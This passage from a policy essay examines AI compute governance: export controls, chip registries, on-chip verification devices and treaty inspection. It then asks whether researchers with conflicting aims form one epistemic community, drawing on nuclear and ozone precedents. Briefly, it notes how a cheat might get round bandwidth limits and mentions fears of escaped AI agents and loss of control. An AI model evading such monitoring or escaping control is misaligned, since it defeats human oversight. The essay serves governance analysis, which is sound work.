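Even so, someone who wants a treaty might support the export registry as a first step. Ansari recommends building governance in layers, starting with domestic regulation, then export controls and chip tracking between rivals, and finally a treaty with its own inspectors. Ansari also wants governments to start coordinating registry standards, customer checks and hardware security specifications before the more ambitious tools are ready.

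The draft halt borrows from American export law. It defines an H100-equivalent partly by total processing performance, the measure BIS uses, and cites the American controls on chips and chip-making equipment as a precedent for its own limits on transfers. Scher and colleagues also think that if governments already knew from tracking where existing chips were, they could retrofit those chips with secure monitoring in one to two years, instead of waiting about four years for new ones to replace them.

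Ansari compares the layers to the history of nuclear governance, in which bilateral agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union preceded wider ones. One weakness of the comparison is that the Soviet Union consented to those agreements, whereas the United States imposed its chip controls on China. The controls can produce useful records and experienced staff without bringing China any closer to accepting inspectors.

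Critics fear that denying China chips will do lasting damage. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while lax controls allow persistent evasion. Analysts dispute how close China is to replacing foreign chips. Among the assessments Ansari collects, Belfield puts self-sufficiency years if not decades away, while Cheung finds some Chinese chips approaching the performance of recent Western designs.

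China wanted to make its own chips before the controls began, and set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, but American policy has given it new reasons to avoid foreign hardware. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, but published no evidence of a back door. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. By November, according to press reports, Chinese authorities had told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips.

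China's regulator objected to chip tracking before Congress had required any, which is the best evidence that the enforcement debate itself breeds distrust of the tools. The objection gives little reason to think that selling more chips would restore trust, since Beijing discouraged use of the H20 even though the chip was legal to sell.

A Chinese chip industry would make verification harder but not impossible. China, too, would have a limited number of advanced factories, and the draft halt agreement would place inspectors in them. But the United States could not build its preferred controls into Chinese designs, and it would have to work out how many chips the factories had made before the inspectors arrived. If China sold chips or factory equipment to countries outside the agreement, there would be more suppliers to watch.

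The way Congress has packaged its chip bills may add to the distrust. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) listed three chip measures for possible inclusion in the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed by 4 December to attach them. The Chip Security Act would then pass alongside a ban on selling China the best American chips. Huizenga's version would also require a yearly report on how the Chinese military's rocket force uses AI.

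*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes the Chinese embassy's response to the three bills in July. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. Liu objected to disrupting supply chains and blocking Chinese companies but didn't single out location checks, so the statement doesn't show whether China would accept checks that applied equally to both countries.

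Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations between China and the United States were hampering cooperation on AI risks. But the controls have not prevented talks. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Neither government has announced that it will let the other count its chips.

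On this evidence, export enforcement develops techniques that a later treaty could use, but makes consent to that treaty harder to get. Whether it helps more than it harms depends on when the treaty is negotiated. If governments negotiated a halt within a few years, they could still use the concentrated supply chain and existing records. The longer they waited, the more Chinese-made chips they would have to find without the help of those records.

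### Designs for more than one aim

Engineers have proposed designs that could serve several aims at once. Scher and Thiergart are particularly hopeful about strict limits on the connections between pods of chips. In their example, a pod of 128 chips has only enough outside bandwidth to send and receive text, so it can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently join other pods in a large training run.

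The difference in data is large. If a group produces 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, it sends 0.4 megabytes a second. At that rate, one full set of updates for a model with 70 billion parameters (140 gigabytes) would take

140,000 ÷ 0.4 = 350,000 seconds,

or about four days. A developer could narrow the gap by compressing the updates. A group of 128 H100s could also reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in about three months, on the assumptions that favour a cheat, so a strict halt would need smaller groups or further checks.

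Under a halt, hardware suited to running models but not to training the largest ones would let both countries keep using existing models without showing inspectors their code. An exporter could also sell this hardware to China. Supporters of a national lead would have to accept that China could run more AI, including for military purposes. Supporters of a pause would be relying on existing models not to do dangerous research. Conditional scaling would gain least, because developers following it want to keep training and would need separate facilities to do so.

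Scher and Thiergart also discuss tests that one country could run on another's models. A trusted execution environment would run only code that both governments had approved and would keep the model's weights hidden from the tester. The environment could also help show that the tested model was the one in use. Such tests would suit conditional scaling, since both countries could agree to stop or add safeguards when a model failed. Supporters of a pause would have to give up a fixed ceiling and trust tests that Scher and Thiergart consider immature. Supporters of a national lead would have to let China learn how capable American models were.

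Two governments could use a jointly designed security processor, such as the FlexHEG device, to enforce a ceiling, and a domestic regulator could use it to check a developer's reported compute. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. For China to trust the device, Chinese engineers would have to inspect the design and probably test samples, and neither government could hold a secret key. The United States would therefore lose the power to change the rules alone, which is much of the reason on-chip controls are attractive as a way to deny China compute.

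Ansari describes a related idea, in which a large training run could start only after every required party had signed it cryptographically, much as a nuclear launch needs two people. Governments that wanted a halt could refuse all requests, and those that preferred conditional scaling could sign once a developer had met the safety requirements. The same hardware would serve either policy. Supporters of conditional scaling would have to accept that a rival could block a model that had passed every test, and supporters of a pause would have to accept that frontier training could restart as soon as the signatories changed their minds. Supporters of a national lead would have to concede even more, because the United States would need China's signature to stay ahead.

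## What a common policy enterprise is

People could campaign together for chips that need both an American and a Chinese signature but disagree about when either government should sign. Whether they form one expert community depends on how much members of such a community must have in common.

### Four things an expert community shares

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, set out to explain how governments decide what they want when a problem is too technical for them to understand unaided. They turn to networks of experts, who can then shape policy in several countries at once. Haas calls such a network an epistemic community if its members have four things in common:

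1. Values, which give them a reason to act.
2. Causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field, from which they work out what each possible policy would achieve.
3. Standards of validity, meaning agreed ways of weighing evidence.
4. A common policy enterprise, "a set of common practices associated with a set of problems" to which members apply their professional skills, presumably because they believe that human welfare will gain.

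The list leaves out how these are connected, but later in the article Haas writes that members apply their causal knowledge to the policy enterprise in line with their normative objectives. Members therefore take their goal from their values and use their causal beliefs to identify the actions that would reach it. The enterprise consists of carrying out those actions.

Suppose a group of transport researchers values clean air, believes that traffic causes most of a city's pollution, and advises the council to charge drivers for entering the centre. If measurements showed that the pollution came mainly from boilers, the researchers would value clean air just as much but would have no reason to recommend the charge. Their standards of validity would determine whether they accepted the measurements.

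*Epistemic Communities* (Dunlop, 2011), a review of the research that followed, concludes that Haas treats the causal beliefs and the standards of validity as non-negotiable. Unlike an interest group, an epistemic community withholds its advice when it can't settle a serious challenge to its causal beliefs.

### Experts, lobbies and professions

Haas uses these features to separate epistemic communities from other groups that try to influence policy.

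| Group | Shared values | Shared causal beliefs | Agreed body of knowledge | Shared interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic communities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interest groups and social movements | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Disciplines and professions | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bureaucratic coalitions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Legislators and government agencies | No | No | No | No |

Economists as a whole are a profession. They have similar training and methods, but they want different things from the economy. Keynesians could be an epistemic community within that profession, because they share a view of how governments should manage demand and work on projects based on that view. Members of interest groups and social movements know what they want, but they may disagree about what causes the problem they are trying to solve.

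Epistemic communities also have what Haas calls shared aversions. Their members are reluctant to justify a policy with explanations they don't accept, whereas a lobbyist can use any argument that wins votes.

A common policy enterprise does little to distinguish epistemic communities from other groups in this classification. Haas at one point describes it as "common interests", which lobbies also have. According to the article's last page, any group based on knowledge may share a policy enterprise and criteria of validity, but an epistemic community also shares values and causal beliefs. A group could therefore meet the fourth criterion without being an epistemic community.

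Later research gives little guidance on how much agreement is enough. Dunlop found 638 works that cite the 1992 article, but few that identify a community by checking all four criteria. Most use the term for any experts who advise on policy. Cross's *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013) likewise finds that the concept has hardly developed since 1992 and that researchers have applied it mainly to scientists. Even in the original special issue, Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) described the American arms control community as several factions with common ground against their rivals.

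### A tool, a policy and a purpose

Cameras that read number plates are a tool that a city can use to charge drivers, keep old diesel vans out or help the police follow suspects. A policy is a tool with its settings and targets, such as a charge of £15 on every private car that enters the centre on a weekday. A purpose is what someone wants the policy to achieve. Supporters of the charge might want cleaner air, shorter journeys or money for buses.

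People can support the same tool but want incompatible policies for its use. A privacy campaigner might accept congestion charge cameras that delete each image once the driver has paid, while a police chief wants to keep every image for a year. Supporters of the same policy can also have different purposes for years without noticing. If most drivers switched to electric cars, the congestion charge would do much less to clean the air but would still shorten journeys, and its supporters would find out which of them had wanted cleaner air and which had wanted shorter journeys.

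Haas's definition requires more than a shared tool, such as the same cameras, because practices are things people do and members have to direct them at a set of problems. It's less clear that the definition requires a shared policy. Researchers who all measure traffic, model its effects and advise councils have common practices even if one recommends a £5 charge and another £20. Haas doesn't specify how large a disagreement over settings would break up the enterprise, or whether members must describe the problem in the same way.

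The definition is even vaguer about purpose. It mentions a conviction that human welfare will improve, but the word "presumably" makes this an assumption about the members, and almost anyone who proposes a policy would claim to hold it. It also doesn't specify whose welfare counts. Elsewhere Haas attributes members' solidarity to "cosmopolitan beliefs of promoting collective betterment", which suggests the welfare of people everywhere, not of one country or industry.

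A footnote lists several phrases that came up while the contributors prepared the volume and that Haas left out of the formal definition, including "a policy project drawing on shared values". That phrase would have ruled out a common policy enterprise among people with different aims. The formal definition allows one, though the first criterion still requires them to share values before they count as an epistemic community.

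Haas has no term for people who support the same measure for different reasons. Other scholars have proposed several terms, with different implications for how long the support will last.

### Agreeing on the rule and not the reason

Judges who disagree about liberty or equality still have to decide cases together, and quickly. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, argues that they do so through **incompletely theorised agreements**, in which they agree on a result and a modest explanation for it without settling on a general theory. Legislators do this too. They can all vote for a law protecting endangered species, some because they feel obligations to nature, some because ecosystems might become unstable, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

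Sunstein gives a more detailed example, the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged the commission to give offenders what they deserved, but the members ranked the seriousness of crimes differently. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime, but nobody had data linking small changes in a sentence to the number of crimes. The commission gave up on both theories and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences that judges had imposed.

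Agreement can also be incomplete in the opposite direction, since people may accept a general principle, such as racial equality, but disagree about what it requires in a particular case, such as affirmative action. Sunstein notes that such agreement sometimes makes it possible to write a constitution, but it leaves the hard decisions to whoever applies the text.

Sunstein expects agreements on particular results to adapt when circumstances change. Because these agreements don't establish one theory as correct, people can respond to new facts without first overturning a theory. The losers in a case "lose a decision, but not the world", so they have reason to keep taking part. But nobody has settled in advance what would end the agreement. If biologists showed that an endangered beetle had no medical use and no effect on its ecosystem, only the people who felt an obligation to nature would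 still have their original reason to protect it.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed such agreements for AI policy, hoping to unite researchers concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those concerned with much more capable future systems. Both groups might support stricter norms for publishing research that others could misuse, the first to limit disinformation now and the second with later systems in mind. Stix and Maas think this approach suits urgent practical problems when the underlying disagreement has no solution in sight.

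Stix and Maas also see ways such an agreement could go wrong. It may be brittle, because its members have not examined where their reasons diverge and can't predict which new question will split them. Settling early on one policy may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to prefer another. A carelessly worded agreement may express only a vague principle, such as that developers should be responsible. To avoid this, Stix and Maas want agreement on concrete policies, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. In the terms used above, that means agreeing on the settings as well as the tool.

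They hope policymakers would then see "an epistemic community delivering integrated policy proposals". This uses the term more loosely than Haas does, unless a general wish for responsible AI counts as shared values.

### Moral consensus and the balance of power

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, wrote about the basic institutions of a democracy whose citizens will never all share one religion or philosophy. An **overlapping consensus** exists when people with opposing doctrines accept the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), a reference work for law students, gives the example of Catholics who accept such principles based on natural law and secular humanists who accept them on other grounds.

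Rawls contrasts this with a modus vivendi, an arrangement that people accept only because it currently suits their interests. The usual example comes from the European wars of religion. Where Catholics and Protestants tolerated each other only because neither side could win, toleration was likely to end once one side became strong enough. If both had come to believe that persecution was wrong, toleration could have survived the shift in power.

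The two kinds of agreement therefore look the same until power shifts. Rawls expected a consensus based on interests to be fragile, but *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* disputes this with formal models of democracies that enforce their own rules. In such models, a party that loses an election may obey the result purely out of self-interest, because it has a fair chance of winning the next one and would lose a lot by rebelling. Agreements based on interests can last if every side expects to keep gaining from them.

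Rawls meant the idea for constitutions, and it fits a technical regulation only loosely. It raises the question of whether a regulation's supporters would keep the rule if they became strong enough to do without it.

### Coalitions, museum specimens and Sunday liquor laws

The political scientist Paul Sabatier introduced the concept of the **advocacy coalition** in 1988 to explain why the same allies often face the same opponents for a decade or more. A coalition includes officials, researchers, journalists and campaigners who hold similar beliefs and work together. Sabatier sorted those beliefs into three layers. The deep core is a person's basic outlook, such as the relative importance of freedom and security. The policy core covers the main goals and causes in one field of policy. Secondary beliefs concern details such as deadlines, budgets and methods of measurement.

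One of Sabatier's examples was American air pollution policy. A coalition of environmental and health groups and their allies in government put public health ahead of cost, while a coalition led by industrial polluters wanted to balance the two. Sabatier predicted that coalition members under pressure would give up secondary beliefs before their policy core, which usually changes only after a shock from outside the field. Dunlop points out that Haas's framework doesn't rank beliefs this way, so it doesn't show which ones a community's members would give up first. For Sabatier, people who agree on a policy tool but have different policy cores belong to different coalitions that happen to agree on a detail.

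Some groups cooperate without agreeing on any policy. In a 1989 article, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer studied the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. The museum's director wanted evidence about how changing environments drive evolution, its patron wanted a record of California's wildlife before it disappeared, and the trappers who supplied animals wanted to be paid. They could work together because everyone handled the same specimens and followed the same instructions for labelling them.

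Star and Griesemer called such things **boundary objects**. Each group can adapt a boundary object to its own work, but the object stays similar enough for all of them to recognise. The museum's maps of California all had the same outline, but collectors marked trails and campsites on theirs and biologists marked ecological zones. The theory explains how people cooperate without consensus better than it predicts when they will stop, but it does imply that trouble starts when one group needs to change a part of the object that another relies on. For example, a trapper who left off the label would still have been paid, but the skin would have been useless to the director.

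In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described the **bootleggers and Baptists** coalition, in which one group supplies a moral argument that politicians can repeat in public, and another supports the same rule because it profits from it. The two groups need not meet or like each other. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained from these laws, which removed their legal competitors for a day.

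Yandle's theory predicts that such rules will last and that their details will suit whoever profits from them. If the profit disappears, the bootleggers stop supporting the rule, whatever the Baptists think of it. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler had already documented an example in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). American rules of the late 1970s in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and producers of high-sulphur coal wanted to stop power companies from cutting pollution more cheaply by switching to low-sulphur coal.

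### Telling them apart

While a policy suits everyone, all these groups support it and so behave alike. An observer learns more about them when circumstances change. The table returns to the example of the city that charges drivers, but now most of their cars are electric.

| If the supporters were | Then they would probably |
|---|---|
| An epistemic community devoted to clean air | Stop recommending the charge and explain why |
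| Parties to an incompletely theorised agreement | Split, with those who wanted shorter journeys still in favour |
| Parties to an overlapping consensus | Keep the charge as long as each side thought it fair, whoever ran the council |
| An advocacy coalition | Stay together and change details, for instance by charging for distance driven |
| Users of a boundary object | Go on sharing the cameras and traffic records, whatever happened to the charge |
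| Bootleggers and Baptists | Lose some idealists, while a bus company that had gained passengers looked for a new public reason |

More than one row can describe the same people, since an epistemic community may join a wider coalition to get its advice adopted.

Without such a change, an observer can still study what people have written. Haas recommends reading members' early publications, speeches and testimony to legislatures, and comparing their models where they have any. If two experts' equations contain different variables, they probably disagree about causes even if they recommend the same policy. An observer can also compare documents written for different audiences. Someone who tells one committee that a policy will clean the air and another that it will help businesses grow may believe both arguments, but an expert who uses an argument they have rejected in print is behaving like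 a lobbyist.

Values are harder to observe than practices, and shared training doesn't guarantee shared values. Dunlop cites a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and Europe whose policy preferences varied with their nationality and whether they leaned left or right. Asking them whether they wanted to improve human welfare would not have revealed these differences.

Disputes over amendments are often more informative than general statements of support, because an amendment makes people choose between purposes that the original policy served together. Suppose a councillor proposes replacing the charge with a cheaper measure that would clean the air just as well but leave traffic as heavy as before. Supporters who wanted clean air would have no reason to object, but the bus company and those who wanted shorter journeys would vote against it.

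## Whether shared tools with different aims pass the test

Haas's definition of an epistemic community excludes most of the organisations that endorsed the Chip Security Act, because they are lobbies. The researchers who estimate training runs, design inspections and advise governments on chips might qualify. They work for all three programs, and there are serious arguments for and against the claim that they share a policy enterprise.

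### The argument for a common enterprise

1. The researchers share practices. They estimate training compute, count chips, design ways to check what chips are doing, and advise governments on all of this.
2. They direct these practices at a shared problem, catastrophic harm from advanced AI.
3. They share a causal model in which compute drives capability, so a government that controls compute can influence what developers build and when.
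4. They believe that people will be better off if governments have this control.
5. Haas's fourth criterion asks for nothing more, so the researchers have a common policy enterprise.

Treaty designers and export-control analysts both convert clusters into H100-equivalents. This shared method is more specific than what premise 1 describes, which a critic could say is also true of customs officers and data-centre accountants. The researchers' skills do differ, since tracing a parent company is legal work and checking a training transcript takes cryptography, but Haas allows a community to draw its members from several professions.

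Premise 2 is less secure, because "catastrophic harm" covers more than one problem. People who fear losing control of AI see danger in the first superintelligent system, whoever builds it, while people who mainly fear AI-powered dictatorship would count it a success if an American company built that system first and kept control of it. Defenders can reply that Haas's wording allows for a set of problems, and that many people have both fears. Amodei, for example, worries about both swarms of escaped AI agents and permanent repression. But that reply fails when the remedies conflict. If an American company delays a model for a month of testing and its Chinese rival carries on, the delay reduces the risk of an accident but also shortens the American lead, so an adviser has to decide which danger matters more.

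The causal model in premise 3 covers only part of the causal chain from a policy to its result. Researchers in all three programs expect a developer with fewer chips to progress more slowly. Advocates of a national lead also expect a lead to allow time for caution, which pause advocates dispute. Supporters of conditional scaling rely on tests to reveal a dangerous model in time. Haas's second criterion also covers these further steps, about which the researchers disagree.

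Defenders can point out that Haas also expects intense debate inside a community, but he expects members to refine their ideas and reach a new consensus. Research has not yet produced a consensus on whether a lead makes AI safer. It could narrow some of the disagreement, for instance by showing whether companies with a comfortable lead spend longer on safety tests.

As for premise 4, an advocate of denial accepts that Chinese hospitals and universities will have less computing power, which does not look like concern for human welfare in general. Amodei would answer that people living under autocracies have the most to lose from AI-powered repression. Someone who sincerely believes this satisfies the premise, but almost anyone who proposes a policy could satisfy it in the same way, so it adds little support to the conclusion.

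### The argument against

1. A policy enterprise has to produce advice that a government can act on.
2. Advice about restricting AI has to specify whom to restrict and until when.
3. The three programs contradict one another on both points.
4. The researchers therefore have no common policy enterprise.

Pause advocates would restrict every developer, supporters of conditional scaling would restrict only those whose safeguards fall short, and advocates of a national lead would restrict only rivals. They differ just as much on the conditions for lifting the restrictions.

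One objection is that experts can advise a government without recommending a policy. Haas lists four services they provide: they explain causes and likely results, trace the links between issues, help governments work out their own interests, and help formulate policies. A cryptographer who tells a minister that inspectors could check a training run without seeing the model's weights has given useful advice without naming a target.

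Even so, technical advice often depends on whom a measure is meant to stop. Nobody can say whether a location check is good enough without knowing who might try to cheat it. An engineer can, however, assess the check separately for each kind of attacker, as Ansari does with three tiers. Premise 2 is therefore too strong for technical advice, but it applies to any restriction that a minister would have to sign.

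Premise 3 faces a different objection, that the programs could follow one another. A government might deny chips to China now, require safety tests at home next, and negotiate limits for everyone later. Many people in the field hold some mixture of these views. The sequence works only if the early steps don't rule out the later ones, and researchers disagree about whether export controls make a treaty harder to reach. Some decisions also can't wait for the later steps. American officials are already deciding whether to license H200 sales to China, and Congress has to choose whether a chip registry will cover American data centres.

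The conclusion also doesn't necessarily follow from the premises. People with different ultimate aims may still have a common enterprise for decades, as the history of nuclear arms control suggests.

### Arms control without agreement on disarmament

Some of the American experts who developed nuclear arms control in the 1950s and 1960s hoped to get rid of nuclear weapons, while others thought the weapons prevented war and wanted to make deterrence more stable. Adler nevertheless treats them as one epistemic community and credits it with the ideas behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles.

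The case for limiting missile defences appealed both to people who wanted fewer weapons and to people who wanted stable deterrence. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 900 of the other's. The 100 that survive are enough to deter the attack. If the attacker also had a defence that could stop 100 missiles, striking first might look safe, and the other country would have to build more missiles to restore the balance.

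The Soviet government disagreed at first. When American leaders raised the idea at a summit in 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin objected that defensive weapons save lives. Adler argues that the American government based its negotiations on the experts' ideas, that the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and that both governments then wrote them into the treaty. The treaty allowed each country to have defences at two sites, later reduced to one, and to check on the other by satellite.

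The treaty lasted 30 years. Both governments stayed in it because they expected to be worse off in an unrestricted race. Some of the experts changed sides, but their different aims did not break the treaty. Donald Brennan, who had edited a leading collection on arms control in 1961, later campaigned for missile defence and used the acronym MAD, for mutual assured destruction, to ridicule the reasoning behind the treaty. Events outside the expert community ended it. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and President George W. Bush withdrew the United States in 2002 because he wanted defences against smaller hostile states.

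Adler suggests that this history bears on how much coherence an epistemic community needs. It weakens the argument that compute governance lacks a common enterprise, because the arms controllers had one without agreeing on their ultimate purpose. But they agreed on much more than a tool. The treaty named the parties, set the same two-site limit for both and had no expiry date, and disarmers and believers in deterrence could both recommend it as it stood. Compute researchers have no equivalent of that limit.

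Expert support alone also can't sustain an agreement. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of American–Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, examines how a network of scientists and strategists supported three kinds of joint program. Many of these programs eventually faltered, and observers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests.

### One inspectorate for disarmers and nuclear powers

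Nuclear safeguards are a closer parallel to chip tracking, because governments use safeguards both to limit who has a technology and to prepare for giving it up. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The treaty places no such general duty on the five nuclear powers it recognises. A government that wants to abolish nuclear weapons can support the inspections as practice for verifying abolition, while a nuclear power can support them because they help keep the number of nuclear powers small.

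The parties therefore agreed on how to inspect and whom to inspect, but postponed the question of purpose. The treaty commits them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but sets no date, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

The arrangement has lasted for more than half a century, partly because countries without the bomb have their own reasons to want their neighbours inspected. Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency in 1991 to check each other's nuclear material. But the dispute over purpose has limited improvements to the safeguards. After inspectors found in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons program, the IAEA developed a stronger, voluntary inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil refused to accept further obligations until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament.

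In 2017, 122 governments voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers did not take part. Supporters of abolition had broken with them over policy but kept IAEA safeguards as a tool, and the treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to maintain the safeguards they already have.

Chip tracking could follow the same course, with one set of techniques serving governments that no longer agree on its purpose. But it would start from a weaker position. Countries under IAEA safeguards accepted inspection by treaty in return for benefits including a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology, whereas China has made no similar agreement on chips.

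### Experts who agreed on the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were releasing chlorine high in the atmosphere that destroyed the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) describes how atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers gathered evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and pushed for regulation. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists Molina, Rowland and Richard Benedick, a State Department official, among the community's members.

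These experts shared an aim as well as a tool. UCLouvain's teaching case *La communauté épistémique de l’ozone* identifies protecting the ozone layer as their common political project and reports that they thought the danger justified immediate action. They were much less certain about the numbers. At least 192 chemical reactions take place in the stratosphere, and most models included only some of them. The projected harm to public health was 90% greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5% a year than if they grew by 1.2%.

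The tool was a form of bookkeeping that resembles a chip registry. American negotiators wanted to calculate each country's consumption of CFCs as

consumption = production − exports + imports − amounts destroyed.

A country that made 100,000 tonnes, exported 30,000, imported 10,000 and destroyed 5,000 would have consumed 75,000. The experts agreed that this figure should fall in every country until the atmosphere recovered.

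Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and agreed on a full ban in 1990. By January 2024 the protocol had 198 parties. It has survived disputes among them. In 2003, according to E-International Relations, the United States warned that its leadership role might suffer if it did not get its way over methyl bromide, a pesticide used on strawberry fields.

Critics doubt that the experts' unity explains this success. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, points out that the most important scientific report on long-term ozone loss appeared a year after the Montreal negotiations, and that it showed ozone was declining but did not settle the cause. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, and cheap substitutes were becoming available. American producers had also faced a ban on CFCs in spray cans since the late 1970s and wanted the same restrictions on their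 European competitors. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue that DuPont, the largest producer, helped shape the treaty because it expected the substitutes to be more profitable. In 1988, the head of its CFC division described an opportunity for a "billion-pound market", according to Dialogue Earth.

The ozone case therefore can't prove that experts need a common aim, since the treaty might have succeeded largely because it suited DuPont. It does show that a common aim helps people agree on when a problem is solved. Grundmann calls ozone depletion a "tame" problem because it has a recognisable solution, a return to pre-industrial levels of chlorine. Supporters of compute governance share no such measure. National-lead advocates would count ten years of American leadership in AI as a success, while pause advocates might see ten years of growing danger.

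Chip production is about as concentrated as CFC production was, but Nvidia would have nothing more profitable to sell if frontier training stopped. A halt would therefore have to last without the kind of industry support that DuPont gave the Montreal Protocol.

### Three advisers and a minister

Suppose engineers invent a device that fits any AI chip, old or new, and reports where the chip is and how much computation it has done for each training run. Nobody can falsify the reports. A minister in the leading AI country asks one adviser from each program what to do with the device.

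The pause adviser recommends offering the device to the rival government at once. Under this plan, both countries would fit it to every large cluster, show each other the reports and ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban would last until researchers have shown they can control superintelligence, even if that takes decades.

The adviser who favours conditional scaling would start with domestic developers. Every large developer should install the device, and a run above an agreed size should trigger safety tests. Developers may continue once their safeguards are good enough for the model. The minister should then invite the rival to adopt the same rules.

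The national-lead adviser would put the device on exported chips first, to stop smuggling and block rentals to the rival's companies. The adviser would not let the rival see reports from domestic data centres, and would tell the minister to keep the controls for as long as the rival is a threat and use the time gained to make domestic AI safer.

Advocates of a pause, of conditional scaling and of a national lead would all want engineers to test the device by attacking it before anyone relied on it. They would also all want to know where the rival's chips are. They disagree about whose chips should carry the device first, who may read the reports and when the restrictions should end.

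The minister then learns that a company has begun a training run on 100,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, the run will pass 10²⁴ FLOP after about seven hours and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. The advice depends on whose company it is and what safeguards it has.

| Who is training | Pause adviser | Conditional-scaling adviser | National-lead adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic company, good safeguards | Stop the run | Let it continue | Let it continue |
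| Domestic company, poor safeguards | Stop the run | Stop it until the safeguards improve | Stop it only if the lead is long enough |
| Rival's company, good safeguards | Stop the run | Let it continue | Cut off its chips |
| Rival's company, poor safeguards | Stop the run | Stop it until the safeguards improve | Cut off its chips |

The pause adviser gives the same answer every time. The conditional-scaling adviser's answer changes with the company's safeguards, and the national-lead adviser's mainly with its nationality. Unless the domestic lead is long, all three agree on stopping the run only when the company is from a rival country and has poor safeguards. Export controls mostly concern Chinese developers, whom many supporters of the controls consider careless or dangerous. That may be why people from all three programs have been able to support the controls.

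Now suppose the rival offers to put the device on all its chips if the minister lifts the export controls. The pause adviser would accept if both sides also stopped large training runs. The conditional-scaling adviser would accept if both sides adopted the same safety tests. The national-lead adviser would probably refuse, because unrestricted sales would help the rival catch up, but might accept a narrower deal, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons.

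Real advisers are less consistent than these three. Someone who wants a lead only to gain time for caution would be quicker to stop a careless domestic company than someone who wants military superiority. Having the device would soon make clear which of these motives an adviser had. Until something like it exists, all three can recommend more research and put off the harder question.

### Three possible verdicts

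People who read Haas's fourth criterion literally could conclude that compute governance is already a common enterprise. So could people who regard export controls, domestic safety law and a treaty as stages of one plan. The arms controllers are the best precedent for this view.

Agreement on a complete policy would be good evidence that the shared tools pass the test. Researchers from all three programs might jointly recommend a limit on training, say which countries it should bind and set a condition for lifting it. Support from a group that had something to lose by giving it would also count, for example if advocates of a national lead asked Congress to include American data centres in a registry that China could read.

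A willingness to give up the tools would also suggest that the advocates form a genuine expert community. Haas cites international commodity agreements, where new research led to a consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and efforts to coordinate policy collapsed. If better algorithms made chips a poor guide to AI capability, members of a genuine expert community would say so and stop recommending controls on chips, even if the controls were still popular in Congress.

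A more modest verdict is that the researchers have a common enterprise limited to building the tools. Engineers and verification specialists could share it most easily, as could those who wrote the founding paper, despite their differences. On this view, they agree that governments can't check one another's claims about AI and would be better off with the option of doing so. Haas describes a similar division in Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement that Britain and the United States negotiated after the Second World War, where experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict.

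Technical work that continues despite political disputes would support the verdict. For example, researchers who disagree about a halt might test the same location check, accept the same standard of proof and publish the check's failures. The evidence would be stronger if Chinese researchers took part. The verdict would lose support if specialists began refusing to work on a mechanism because of who would control it, which is most likely to happen with remote shutdown.

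It is debatable whether building tools is a *policy* enterprise at all. A government that can track and disable chips may use that power to protect people or to dominate them, so judging the effect on human welfare requires a view of how governments will behave. Anyone who accepts this verdict has to believe that governments will mostly use the tools well, or that having no tools would be worse.

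The remaining verdict is that compute governance has brought together a **temporary coalition**. This view might appeal to people who follow the campaigns more closely than the research, or who expect the goals of gaining a lead and halting development to conflict within a few years. Haas expects alliances like this. During efforts to clean up the Mediterranean, several groups of natural scientists allied with an epistemic community of ecologists. They shared some of its causal beliefs and policy concerns, but not all of its beliefs or its values.

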